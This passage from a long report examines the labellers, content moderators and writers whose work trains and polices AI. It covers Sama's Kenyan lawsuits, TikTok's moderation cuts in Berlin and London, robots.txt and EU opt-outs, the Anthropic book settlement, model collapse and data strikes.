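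Sama said it had dismissed Motaung for bullying and coercing his colleagues. Vota notes that the dismissal letter also accused him of putting the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk. No strike took place. Collective Action in Tech credits Sama with explaining the role more openly to new recruits afterwards, so the campaign achieved one of its demands.

Sama began working for OpenAI in late 2021. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. The lowest-paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023). TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said that this fee also covered its buildings, managers and quality checks.

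Sama ended the contract early, in February 2022. It told TIME that OpenAI had added instructions to collect some illegal types of image, and that Sama's staff in East Africa had raised concerns. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images. Sama evidently listened to its staff, and it had the authority to act on their objection by giving up the client. But the workers had no say in what happened next. Vota writes that most of them moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs.

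### The dispute over who employed the moderators

Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. Sama denied the claims. Meta argued that it had never employed him, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*. Motaung's lawyers replied that Sama had acted as Meta's agent, because Sama's staff worked in Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement.

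In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and cut about 200 jobs. Sama said the decision was its own and that it wanted to concentrate on labelling images and video. Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, writes that Meta decided to close the centre. More than 180 moderators then sued over their dismissal and alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Nothias and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre give the following order of events in the two cases.

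| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Motaung sues Meta and Sama |
| February 2023 | The labour court decides that it can hear his case against Meta |
| March 2023 | More than 180 moderators sue over the loss of their jobs |
| June 2023 | The court orders Sama to keep paying them and Meta to provide medical and psychological care |
| August 2023 | Meta agrees to mediation, which fails |
| December 2023 | The court refuses to hold Meta in contempt |
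| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal rejects Meta's appeals in both cases |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones a ruling in Motaung's case |

In the moderators' case, a judge treated Meta as their "true employer", partly because they reviewed posts in Facebook's own software. By this reasoning, a company that designs the tool, sets the rules and measures the pace can't easily disclaim responsibility for working conditions because a contractor signs the payslips. But the finding was interim, and neither case had reached a full trial by early 2026.

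Court orders did not reliably get moderators paid either. Njanja (2023) reported in *Meta content review partner Sama told by court to pay moderator* that moderators picketed Sama's office in spring 2023 because some had not received their April pay, and that a judge had to order Sama to pay them. Sama had earlier said in a public statement that it was following Kenyan law and withholding nothing it lawfully owed.

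Workers also built organisations that did not depend on a single employer. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed the African Content Moderators Union, the first of its kind on the continent. The Data Labelers Association campaigns for higher pay, mental health care, better benefits and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, told Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, that he had annotated pornography for eight hours a day. He then took a second job writing the messages of supposed AI companions, using personas that software assigned to him.

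Technology companies could also put pressure on the government. In a petition supported by the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, 35 workers challenged a bill they believed would shield outsourcing firms. They said that Kenya's president had promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the majority leader had confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless the bill passed.

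### The end of the Meta contract

Sama kept labelling data for Meta after it gave up moderation. On 27 February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that Sama's workers were labelling footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including scenes of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. The workers could see a problem that the people in the footage could not, but according to The Next Web, they could not contact those people, had no way to flag clips that seemed to lack consent, and would have risked their jobs by refusing.

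On 16 April, Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Booth's *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract* (2026) reported that the employees received six days' notice.

The parties disagree about the reason for Meta's decision. Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, but did not specify which ones. Sama said Meta had never told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against workers who had spoken to journalists. The gap of less than seven weeks is consistent with his account, but also with Meta wanting to distance itself from a contractor while regulators in Britain and Kenya were asking how the footage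 was handled. Meta's decision eliminated more than 1,000 jobs, and most of the people who lost them had never spoken to a reporter.

Sama began to liquidate its assets in November, according to a letter to creditors described in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026). The lawsuits can hardly be the whole explanation, because Sama kept operating for almost four years after Motaung sued, and it announced the mass redundancies only when Meta left. Vota had argued two weeks earlier that the main weakness of Sama's Nairobi business was its reliance on one client.

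Whether Meta is responsible matters more after the liquidation, since former workers may recover little from a company that no longer operates. On 17 November, Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the Oversight Lab was demanding compensation for the workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

### Expert labellers

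Some labellers now earn far more than Sama's staff did. Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI models, said in October 2025 that it paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average. Many of them have other careers, so they can turn down a badly paid or unpleasant project more easily than someone who depends on labelling.

Skilled labellers can also gain a say in the rules. *HealthBench* (Arora et al., 2025) describes a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians. The physicians wrote the criteria for judging answers, such as whether a reply told the user to seek emergency care, and assigned points to each. Another AI model then applied the criteria. These physicians had far more influence than a worker who picks one of two answers, because they decided what counted as a good answer. OpenAI still designed the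 project and could decide what to do about a poor score.

Google's contracted raters had less say, although many held advanced degrees. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, and judged answers from Google's Gemini models. They could once skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that under new guidelines they had to stop skipping such questions, rate the parts they understood and note their lack of expertise. Google replied that raters also gave useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms. Even if both points are true, raters could no longer decline to judge, say, a medical answer they did not understand.

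GlobalLogic dismissed more than 200 raters in August 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) reported that two workers had complained to the American labour regulator, alleging that the company had dismissed them unfairly after they spoke up. Google responded much as Meta had in Nairobi, saying that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the raters' employers, were responsible for their working conditions. Some raters suspected that they were training their replacement, because internal documents indicated that GlobalLogic was using their ratings to build a system to rate answers automatically.

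Direct employment by an AI developer did not give labellers much more security. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of the roughly 1,500 people on its data annotation team, Business Insider reported. The company had just made staff take tests to sort them by skill. It told those it dismissed that it would cut back on generalists and hire ten times as many specialists. It promised to pay them until their contracts ended or until 30 November, but revoked their access to its systems the same day.

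## What do content moderators decide, and what is decided for them?

Content moderators decide which posts stay on a social media platform. They have some authority over individual posts because their decisions usually take effect at once, whereas a labeller's tag only influences a future model. Other people decide which rules moderators apply, how long they have for each post and how many posts software handles without them.

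### One post from upload to rule change

Suppose a drugs charity posts a 30-second video on an imaginary platform that works much like TikTok or Facebook. The video shows how to test a pill for dangerous contaminants. The platform's rules ban videos that show illegal drugs and make no exception for health advice.

Software examines the video first. TikTok's AI systems review every upload and pass possible problems to people, according to TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), a letter to a British parliamentary committee. Such software is typically a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule. Managers choose the cut-offs, and might have the software remove anything above 95%, send anything between 60% and 95% to a moderator, and leave the rest alone. The charity's video scores 80%, so it joins a queue. Managers also decide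 how to sort the queue, for example by language and urgency, and moderators review the posts they are given.

A moderator who opens the video can remove it, leave it up, limit its audience or pass it to a specialist, but she cannot change the rule. Moderators in London often had as little as six seconds to decide, according to *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025), a press release from Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers' legal claims. In six seconds, she could watch a fifth of the charity's video at normal speed. The average was probably longer, at least in Berlin. A moderator there said in Jacobin's *Berlin's Striking TikTok Workers Stand Up to a Tech Giant* (2025) that employees watched 800 to 1,000 videos a day, or about half a minute each over eight hours.

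The moderator thinks the video could save lives, but she removes it because the rule has no exception. The charity appeals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must give reasons for a removal, and qualified staff must supervise appeals, so software alone cannot decide them. But the person who reviews the appeal applies the same rule and upholds the removal.

Appeals work much better when someone has misapplied a rule. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by Stieffatre for the news agency Agence Europe. The error rate for all decisions is surely lower, because users mostly contest the ones they think are wrong. Users in the EU can also go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes with six platforms, including TikTok and Facebook (*Transparenzbericht*,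 2026). Such bodies overturned 52% of the decisions they examined on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, but they examined only about 1,800 and cannot force a platform to comply.

The charity's best hope is escalation to policy specialists, who may be able to allow an exception or propose a new rule. TikTok (2026) told the same committee that decisions about what its platform permits are the "sole responsibility" of its Trust and Safety department. The head of that department reports to the chief executive. The company also consults councils of outside experts and young people, but it did not mention any formal role for moderators in writing the rules.

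### Accuracy scores

The moderator follows a rule she disagrees with partly because someone may check her decision. Auditors re-examine a sample of each moderator's work, and her accuracy score is the percentage of decisions they agree with. *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019) reports that auditors at a Phoenix contractor that moderated Facebook checked 50 or 60 of a moderator's decisions a week, that Facebook's staff checked some of the auditors' decisions, and that the target score was 95%.

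With a sample of 50, that target allows two disagreements. If a moderator thinks the rule is wrong for one post in 20 and follows her own judgement each time, she can expect two or three disagreements from those posts alone. One ordinary mistake could then put her below the target.

The score measures whether she applied the company's rules as the company reads them, not whether the rules are good. Newton reported that moderators had to leave up the statement that autistic people should be sterilised, but would have removed the same statement about men, because Facebook's policy did not protect autism as it protected race and gender.

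Auditors are senior to moderators but must also follow the rules. In London, TikTok's content quality analysts reviewed the decisions of outsourced moderators abroad, assessed their performance and trained them, according to Foxglove's *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months*. If the moderator had left the charity's video up, an auditor who privately agreed with her would still have to mark her decision as an error.

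### How decisions train the software

Every decision leaves a record that pairs a post with a label, such as "removed: illegal drugs". Engineers can use thousands of these records to train a classifier, which learns to predict what a moderator would do. Meta has said that its detection software learns from reviewers' decisions in this way.

The record shows that the moderator removed the charity's video, but not that she disagreed with the rule. After training on enough such records, the classifier may give the next pill-testing video a score of 97%, and the software will remove it before any moderator sees it. The company still needs people to check samples for mistakes and to label new kinds of post, but it needs fewer people for the kinds they have already judged.

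TikTok's moderators in Berlin based a pay claim on this. Their slogan was "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!", according to the European Federation of Journalists' *TikTok workers on strike to secure collective agreement*.

### How much software decides

The DSA requires very large platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months. The first reports in a standard format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. TikTok publishes several percentages that look alike but measure different things.

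| What TikTok counted | Where | Period | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by automated means, without human review | EU | July–December 2025 | 93.8% |
| Removed by automated means, without human review | EU | January–June 2026 | 94.1% |
| Removed using automated detection | Worldwide | April–June 2026 | More than 97% |
| Misinformation videos removed "proactively" | Worldwide | October–December 2025 | 99.2% of misinformation removals |

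The EU figures come from the trade website Social Media Today, and the third row comes from Elton (2026), *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*. The last row, from TikTok's 2026 letter, covers only misinformation and does not measure automation. "Proactively" means that TikTok found the post before a user or outsider reported it, and staff may have found some of these posts.

All four percentages leave out posts that stayed up. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, so the 5.9% that software did not remove by itself is about six million, or roughly 13 removals per working day for each of the 3,738 moderators TikTok reported for the EU. Even if the Berlin moderator's 800 to 1,000 videos a day was unusually high, most human decisions must have been to leave a post up or to do something else that these figures don't count. The percentages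 also give equal weight to removing an exact copy of a banned clip and removing a borderline political joke.

Error rates also need careful reading. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", Social Media Today reports. If that rate held in the following six months, the software wrongly removed more than two million uploads in the EU. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram. This error rate sounds much lower than TikTok's because it divides mistakes by everything people post, not by removals. It would still allow hundreds of millions of mistakes in three months.

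The number of moderators has fallen sharply. TikTok's 2026 figure for the EU is 41% below the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, although it is 64 higher than the figure from six months earlier. Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in the next one, according to Social Media Today.

### The case for strict rules

Facebook's early moderators had about a page of guidance, which told them in effect to remove whatever made them feel bad. Klonick (2018), in *The New Governors*, explains that the company moved to detailed rules as it gained more users in more countries and hired moderators from more varied backgrounds. The move made sense because two charities that post the same video, one in Polish and the other in Portuguese, should get the same decision whoever is on shift. A moderator who is free to make exceptions could also refuse them to causes she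 dislikes.

But shared rules do not guarantee equal treatment. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to study how it had handled posts about Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR's 2022 report found that Meta had wrongly removed Arabic posts at a higher rate than Hebrew ones. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it sometimes sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. This inequality came from Meta's tools and staffing, which moderators did not control, rather than from moderators having too much freedom.

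Strict rules can also stop reviewers from fixing an error they can see. Meta's Oversight Board described such a case in its 2022 decision on a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and software then automatically removed posts that matched it. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. Reviewers could restore individual posts, but Meta had no effective way to use their repeated corrections to fix the bank.

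Moderators in Berlin also complained of errors. Heise's *Tiktok-employees going on strike against massive job cuts* quotes one who said the AI was making "dangerous mistakes" because it did not understand context. This is weaker evidence than the cartoon case, because it comes from a worker in a dispute over being replaced by that AI and includes no error rate.

This supports giving moderators a way to report a bad rule and get an answer, but it is not a good argument for letting every moderator follow her own conscience. Reporting a rule would not make decisions less consistent, because the moderator could go on removing pill-testing videos until the policy staff replied.

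### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board has authority that moderators lack. Meta created it to review moderation decisions on its platforms. It began work in 2020, and its members include academics and journalists. Facebook would run as usual if the Board closed for a month, but Meta has agreed to obey its rulings on whether a post stays up. The Board's charter requires Meta to carry out a ruling within seven days unless doing so would break the law. It also says Meta should, where it can, apply the ruling to identical posts in the same context.

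The Board's recommendations about rules are only advisory, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn notes. Meta must respond to them within 60 days but may reject them. If the charity had posted its video on Facebook and the Board had taken the case, the Board could have ordered Meta to restore the video, but it could only have recommended that Meta add an exception for health advice to its rules.

Few cases reach a decision by the Board. In 2022, users sent it nearly 1.3 million appeals, and it published about a dozen full decisions, or roughly one for every 100,000 appeals. It has since added faster procedures and issued more than 50 decisions in 2023, still a tiny share of appeals.

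The Oversight Board's advice has probably affected more posts than its rulings. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, with "implementation or progress" on 74% of them. One recommendation led Meta to label AI-generated content. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* states that Meta implemented about 75%, which overstates the result if some were still in progress.

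Meta can also change its rules without asking the Board. In January 2025, it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the Board criticised the changes as hasty, but it could not block them. The Board also depends on Meta for funding, although the money goes through a separate trust.

### TikTok in Berlin

In 2025, TikTok planned to close the Berlin department that moderated German-language videos, along with part of the team that dealt with livestream creators. About 150 people stood to lose their jobs. Their union, ver.di, said in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025) that AI and outside contractors would take over the moderation.

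The workers wanted a collective agreement, and their union, ver.di, asked for severance of three years' pay and an extra 12 months' notice. *TikTok content moderators in Germany strike over AI taking their jobs* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that TikTok refused to negotiate with the union and that workers held a one-day strike on 23 July. TikTok told strikers that it would contact them individually about "violations", according to News Sniffer's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, which reproduces a Guardian report. German law does not require workers to tell their employer before they join a strike. Lomax (2025) reported a four-day strike in September.

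The strikes do not seem to have saved the department. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) lists the 150 German jobs among the moderation jobs that TikTok cut in 2025.

The union's point about contractors matters because a company can describe a move to cheaper labour as automation. TikTok's EU reports suggest that contractors did not take over all of the lost work. Kieran Maynard, who has compared the platforms' reports, says the standard count includes external as well as internal moderators. TikTok's total still fell, though part of the fall may reflect a change in counting, since the October 2024 figure predates the standard format.

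### TikTok in London

London moderators had begun to organise after TikTok changed their working hours and sick pay. They also wanted a say in how their work was run and a bigger part in safety decisions, according to Briefly's *TikTok sued by former workers over alleged union-busting*. On 22 August 2025, seven days before a ballot on union recognition, TikTok told them it planned to end content moderation in London. About 400 lost their jobs before Christmas.

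TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and investing in AI. The chair of the parliamentary committee replied that the company had "come up empty" when asked to show that users would be no less safe, Nation.Cymru reported.

Three former employees took TikTok to an employment tribunal, alleging unfair dismissal and breaches of trade union law. TikTok called the case "baseless", according to TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing*. The workers' lawyers had earlier asked for reinstatement and lost pay. TikTok's cuts in Berlin and the Netherlands support its claim that London was part of a wider restructuring. But Foxglove cites internal documents from May 2025 in which TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year, because some categories needed human judgement.

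Four content quality analysts brought another claim. TikTok had told their team to apply for new jobs as "AI Data Operations Specialists". Foxglove says that the duties were almost identical, and that TikTok gave jobs to non-members but to none of the union members who applied. If the tribunal accepts this, automation will be a poor explanation for who lost their jobs. In November 2026, Elton reported that the dismissed workers were still fighting back.

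### Later cuts

Meta's contractors made similar cuts. Telus, a Canadian company, dismissed 2,062 workers in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The main unions agreed to the terms of the dismissals, but a smaller union asked a court to cancel them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The smaller union alleges that the dismissals were retaliation, since more than half of the workers had started legal action over pay discrimination.

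On 1 July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its workforce there. It also planned 320 new posts, so the net loss would be about 300 people, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). The staff at risk included specialists who write the rules on what TikTok permits, according to a union letter that Israel quotes. These specialists had far more say over the platform than the moderators in Berlin and London, but their jobs were no safer.

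## Do the people whose writing and pictures train AI have a say in it?

Some people whose writing and pictures train AI can keep their work out of future models, and some have received money for its use. Hardly any have a say in how the models behave. Labellers and moderators at least agreed to do a job, but most writers and photographers made their work for other reasons and never heard from the developers that copied it.

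Suppose a nurse writes a blog about treating wounds and answers questions on a medical forum. A crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, collects both for a developer's training data. She can try to stop this in several ways, but most cover only part of her writing.

### How much developers still need human work

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in enormous amounts of text. Image models typically learn from pictures with captions. People made nearly all of this material until models could produce text and pictures too. Developers could then train new models on the output of old ones, which might have ended their dependence on people like the nurse.

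In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that training on AI output could seriously degrade models. They trained one model on real data and each later model only on the output of the one before it, a design that *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calls fully synthetic training. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), rare parts of the original data disappeared and the later models degenerated. This became known as model collapse. In the nurse's field, advice about a rare skin disease would probably disappear before advice about grazed knees.

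The experiment assumed that developers throw the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens if they keep it. The researchers trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set of the same size, and then trained the next model either on the new set alone or on everything collected so far. Errors grew from round to round when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the old stories.

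They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. Call the first model's error 1. If each round replaces the data, every round adds another 1. If each round keeps the data, the new batch is a smaller and smaller part of the whole, and round i adds only 1/i²:

error after n rounds = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 with replacement and about 1.55 without it.

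GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whether or not people wrote it. Keeping the data worked less well for pictures, where models trained on a growing collection of faces still lost details such as glasses.

Developers now deliberately train on synthetic data, such as the examples Anthropic generates from Claude's constitution. A developer can also have a program check a model's answers to mathematics problems and train only on the correct ones. The checking adds information that the model's raw output lacks. People still have to report new events and discoveries. But once a developer has copied the nurse's old posts, they give her no more leverage over it than the past customers had over the bank.

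### Asking crawlers to stay away

The nurse can add a two-line file called robots.txt to her blog to keep out GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. One line names GPTBot and the other disallows the whole site. A crawler that follows this convention, which dates from 1994, reads the file first and leaves. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out that following the file is voluntary, that ignoring it is not clearly illegal, and that site owners cannot name a crawler they have never heard of.

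The file also covers only her own site, so a crawler can still copy her post from another site that republishes it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues removed every site that blocked AI crawlers from a large training set. Before the removal, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the New York Times website. Afterwards, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished its articles.

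The best-known training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) set up test websites and recorded visits from nine AI crawlers over six months. Seven respected the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, while Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read it and ignored it. The study also tested 23 third-party crawlers, 20 of which never requested the file.

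Programs that fetch a page to answer a user's question are less likely to follow robots.txt. ChatGPT's fetcher respected the file in the 2024 tests, but OpenAI now states that "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts each fetch, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026). Anthropic says its bots follow the file even when a user starts the fetch. OpenAI has an argument, since an ordinary browser does not check robots.txt when someone opens a page. But a chatbot's user may see only a summary of the nurse's blog instead of the blog itself.

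TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI bots, has published higher rates of noncompliance, though it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that bots ignored robots.txt in 13% of requests in the second quarter of 2025, and Digiday reports that they did so in 30% of scrapes in the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified on European websites reached pages that were off limits. That figure counts agents rather than requests or scrapes, so it does not show that compliance improved.

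### The European opt-out

European Union law gives these files more force. Developers may mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved this use "by machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations.

Few websites have opted out. In October 2026, Lawenda checked more than 3.4 million working sites in five countries (*Who sets the consent signal?*, 2026). The share that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures are somewhat too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a web archive whose crawler some sites block. In Slovakia, Lawenda could compare the list with the full register of domains and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

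Platforms and hosting companies often made the choice for site owners, which Lawenda calls "delegated consent". They had set 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones by default. When a company switched the opt-out on for its customers, 60% to 95% of their sites had it, compared with at most 2.1% when customers had to switch it on themselves. A protective default helps owners who have never heard of robots.txt, but it makes the opt-out rate poor evidence of what owners want.

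Site owners also often don't hold the rights to the work on their sites. The nurse can opt out for her blog but not for her answers on the forum, because the forum's owner controls that file. A freelance photographer whose pictures appear in an online magazine has the same problem.

### Blocking and charging

A site owner who does not trust crawlers to obey the site's instructions can block them. Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of global internet traffic, can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. According to Lawenda, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new sites since July 2025 whether they want crawlers blocked. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) instead describes the blocking as automatic.

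Cloudflare's data help explain why website owners treat AI crawlers differently from search crawlers. In mid-2025, Google's search crawler copied about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a website. The same ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic.

TollBit sends bots to a paywall instead, where their operators can pay for access. Visits to the paywall, whether or not they led to payment, rose by about 360% in one quarter of 2025.

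Blocking fails when a bot disguises itself as a human visitor, and a site that blocks bots can also lose readers. An owner can use robots.txt to refuse training but allow search, either by naming only training crawlers or by adding a line with "ai-train=no". In the Czech Republic, 93% of opt-outs cover only training, according to Lawenda. Such opt-outs work only if a company uses separate crawlers or respects the line, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that Meta used the same crawlers to collect training data and to fetch pages for its assistant. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare says small sites have to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. A famous newspaper can survive being harder to find more easily than the nurse, whose readers mostly find her through searches. Many creators want such control, but few use the stronger blocking tools, according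 to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

### The Stack Overflow licence

Developers also buy access to large collections, usually from the company that runs a website rather than the people who wrote its contents. On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced that OpenAI would use the site's answers to improve its models (Stack Overflow, 2024). TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* reports that Stack Overflow would benefit from OpenAI's expertise in return. The two companies negotiated the deal and did not publish a price. They announced no role for the programmers in deciding how OpenAI's models should behave.

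Some programmers were angry that nobody had asked for their consent, according to ITPro. A designer at Epic Games named Ben tried to remove his posts from Stack Overflow. Red Sky Alliance's *Stack Overflow Could Suspend your Account* (2024) reports that the site does not let users delete questions that have accepted answers and many votes, so he changed the text instead, and the site suspended his account for a week.

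The site had reasons for its rule. A programmer who meets the same fault years later may need the answer, and several people may have improved it. Users had also granted the site a lasting licence when they posted. But many had done so before anyone trained chatbots on such answers, and the rule, though it protected readers, now stopped these users from deleting work that was being put to a use they had not foreseen. Even a successful deletion would have achieved little, because public copies of the answers already existed.

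Stack Overflow could not exist without its contributors, but it could sell access to their past work without their agreement, and the only thing they could do in response was stop writing new answers.

### The Anthropic settlement

Lawsuits have won authors more money. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over pirated books. A judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, but that the exception did not cover Anthropic's pirated copies, according to Record of Record (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. The court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

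Lawyers for Anthropic and for the three authors negotiated the terms. Other copyright owners could claim their share, object or leave the settlement. By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the books, and valid requests to leave covered only 1,802 books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Authors generally have to split a book's payment with its publisher. The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million and awarded each of the three authors an extra $15,000, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

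In addition to money, some objectors asked for new licensing schemes, credit to sources in Claude's answers, the deletion of models, or an end to training on scanned books. The court rejected all these requests as beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and authors may still sue over Claude's outputs or the company's future conduct, but nobody gained a right to decide how Claude behaves.

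The authors' bargaining power came from copyright law more than from Anthropic's need for their books. Anthropic said it had not used the two pirate collections to train any commercially released model. But damages could in theory have reached $150,000 a book, or about $72 billion in total, so the company had good reason to avoid a trial.

Most people whose work trains AI can't make such a threat. The settlement covered only books with an ISBN or ASIN (Amazon's product number) and a timely US copyright registration, which excludes the nurse's blog. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that it also set no precedent for other AI companies. If other courts accept the judge's view of fair use, a developer could buy one copy of a novel and train on it even if the author objects.

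### Removal after training

Deleting a file does not change a model that has already learned from it. Training adjusts the same set of numbers in response to millions of documents, so the developer cannot simply find the nurse's posts inside the model and delete them. It can train a new model without them, at great expense, or try "unlearning", which covers various methods for weakening what a model has learned from particular data. With some exceptions, EU privacy law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but a general article about wounds may contain no personal data.

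Removal is much easier before training starts. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model whose developers applied website owners' later objections to pages already in their collection. Common Crawl respects opt-outs only at the time of crawling, so a site that blocks crawlers today may still have years of old pages in the archive. Apertus's method would keep the nurse's old blog posts out of the next model if that model's developers checked her robots.txt file again.

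### Data strikes

A large group might be able to withdraw effectively even if one person cannot. In a data strike, users withhold or delete their data to win concessions from a company by making its system worse. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this with film ratings from the recommendation site MovieLens. They removed the ratings of randomly chosen users, retrained the system on the rest, and measured how many of the films people had rated highly appeared at the top of their lists. Strikers could still use the system as guests, who all received the same list based on average ratings.

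With all the data from 6,040 users, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. When 30% of the users went on strike, it found 76.7%. That drop of 0.7 percentage points removed about half the benefit of personalisation, because the system without any personalisation was only 1.4 points worse than the full one. A boycott by the same share of users, who also stopped using the service, cut the result to 53.9%, mainly because they no longer received any recommendations.

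The strike was weaker against a larger dataset.

| Effect of a strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, non-strikers only | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, the remaining users' ratings contained most of the same patterns, so the system hardly needed the strikers' ratings to serve everyone else. Most of the damage came from the strikers themselves getting poorer recommendations. For language models, the last row is probably the better guide, because a writer who withdraws her work from training still gets the same answers from the chatbot as everyone else.

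A group with unusual tastes can do more harm, though mostly to people like its own members. When half of the women went on strike, results for the remaining women fell about four times as much as results for men. A strike by nurses might make a chatbot less useful mainly to other nurses.

Withdrawing one person's data has almost no effect on a model, because each extra piece of data usually improves it less than the one before. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the nurse has written 500 posts of 1,000 tokens each, they make up one part in 30 million of that data, and thousands of other pages repeat most of what she wrote. Withdrawing them would matter more if they contained a fact that she alone had recorded. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people must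 act together to have a meaningful influence on such systems.

Even large withdrawals of text may not make a language model much worse. Fan and colleagues trained one model on their whole collection and another without the sites that had blocked AI crawlers, which removed 8% of the text. The first averaged 42.5% on ten general tests and the second 42.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%, because other sites had repeated enough of the news to make up for the loss.

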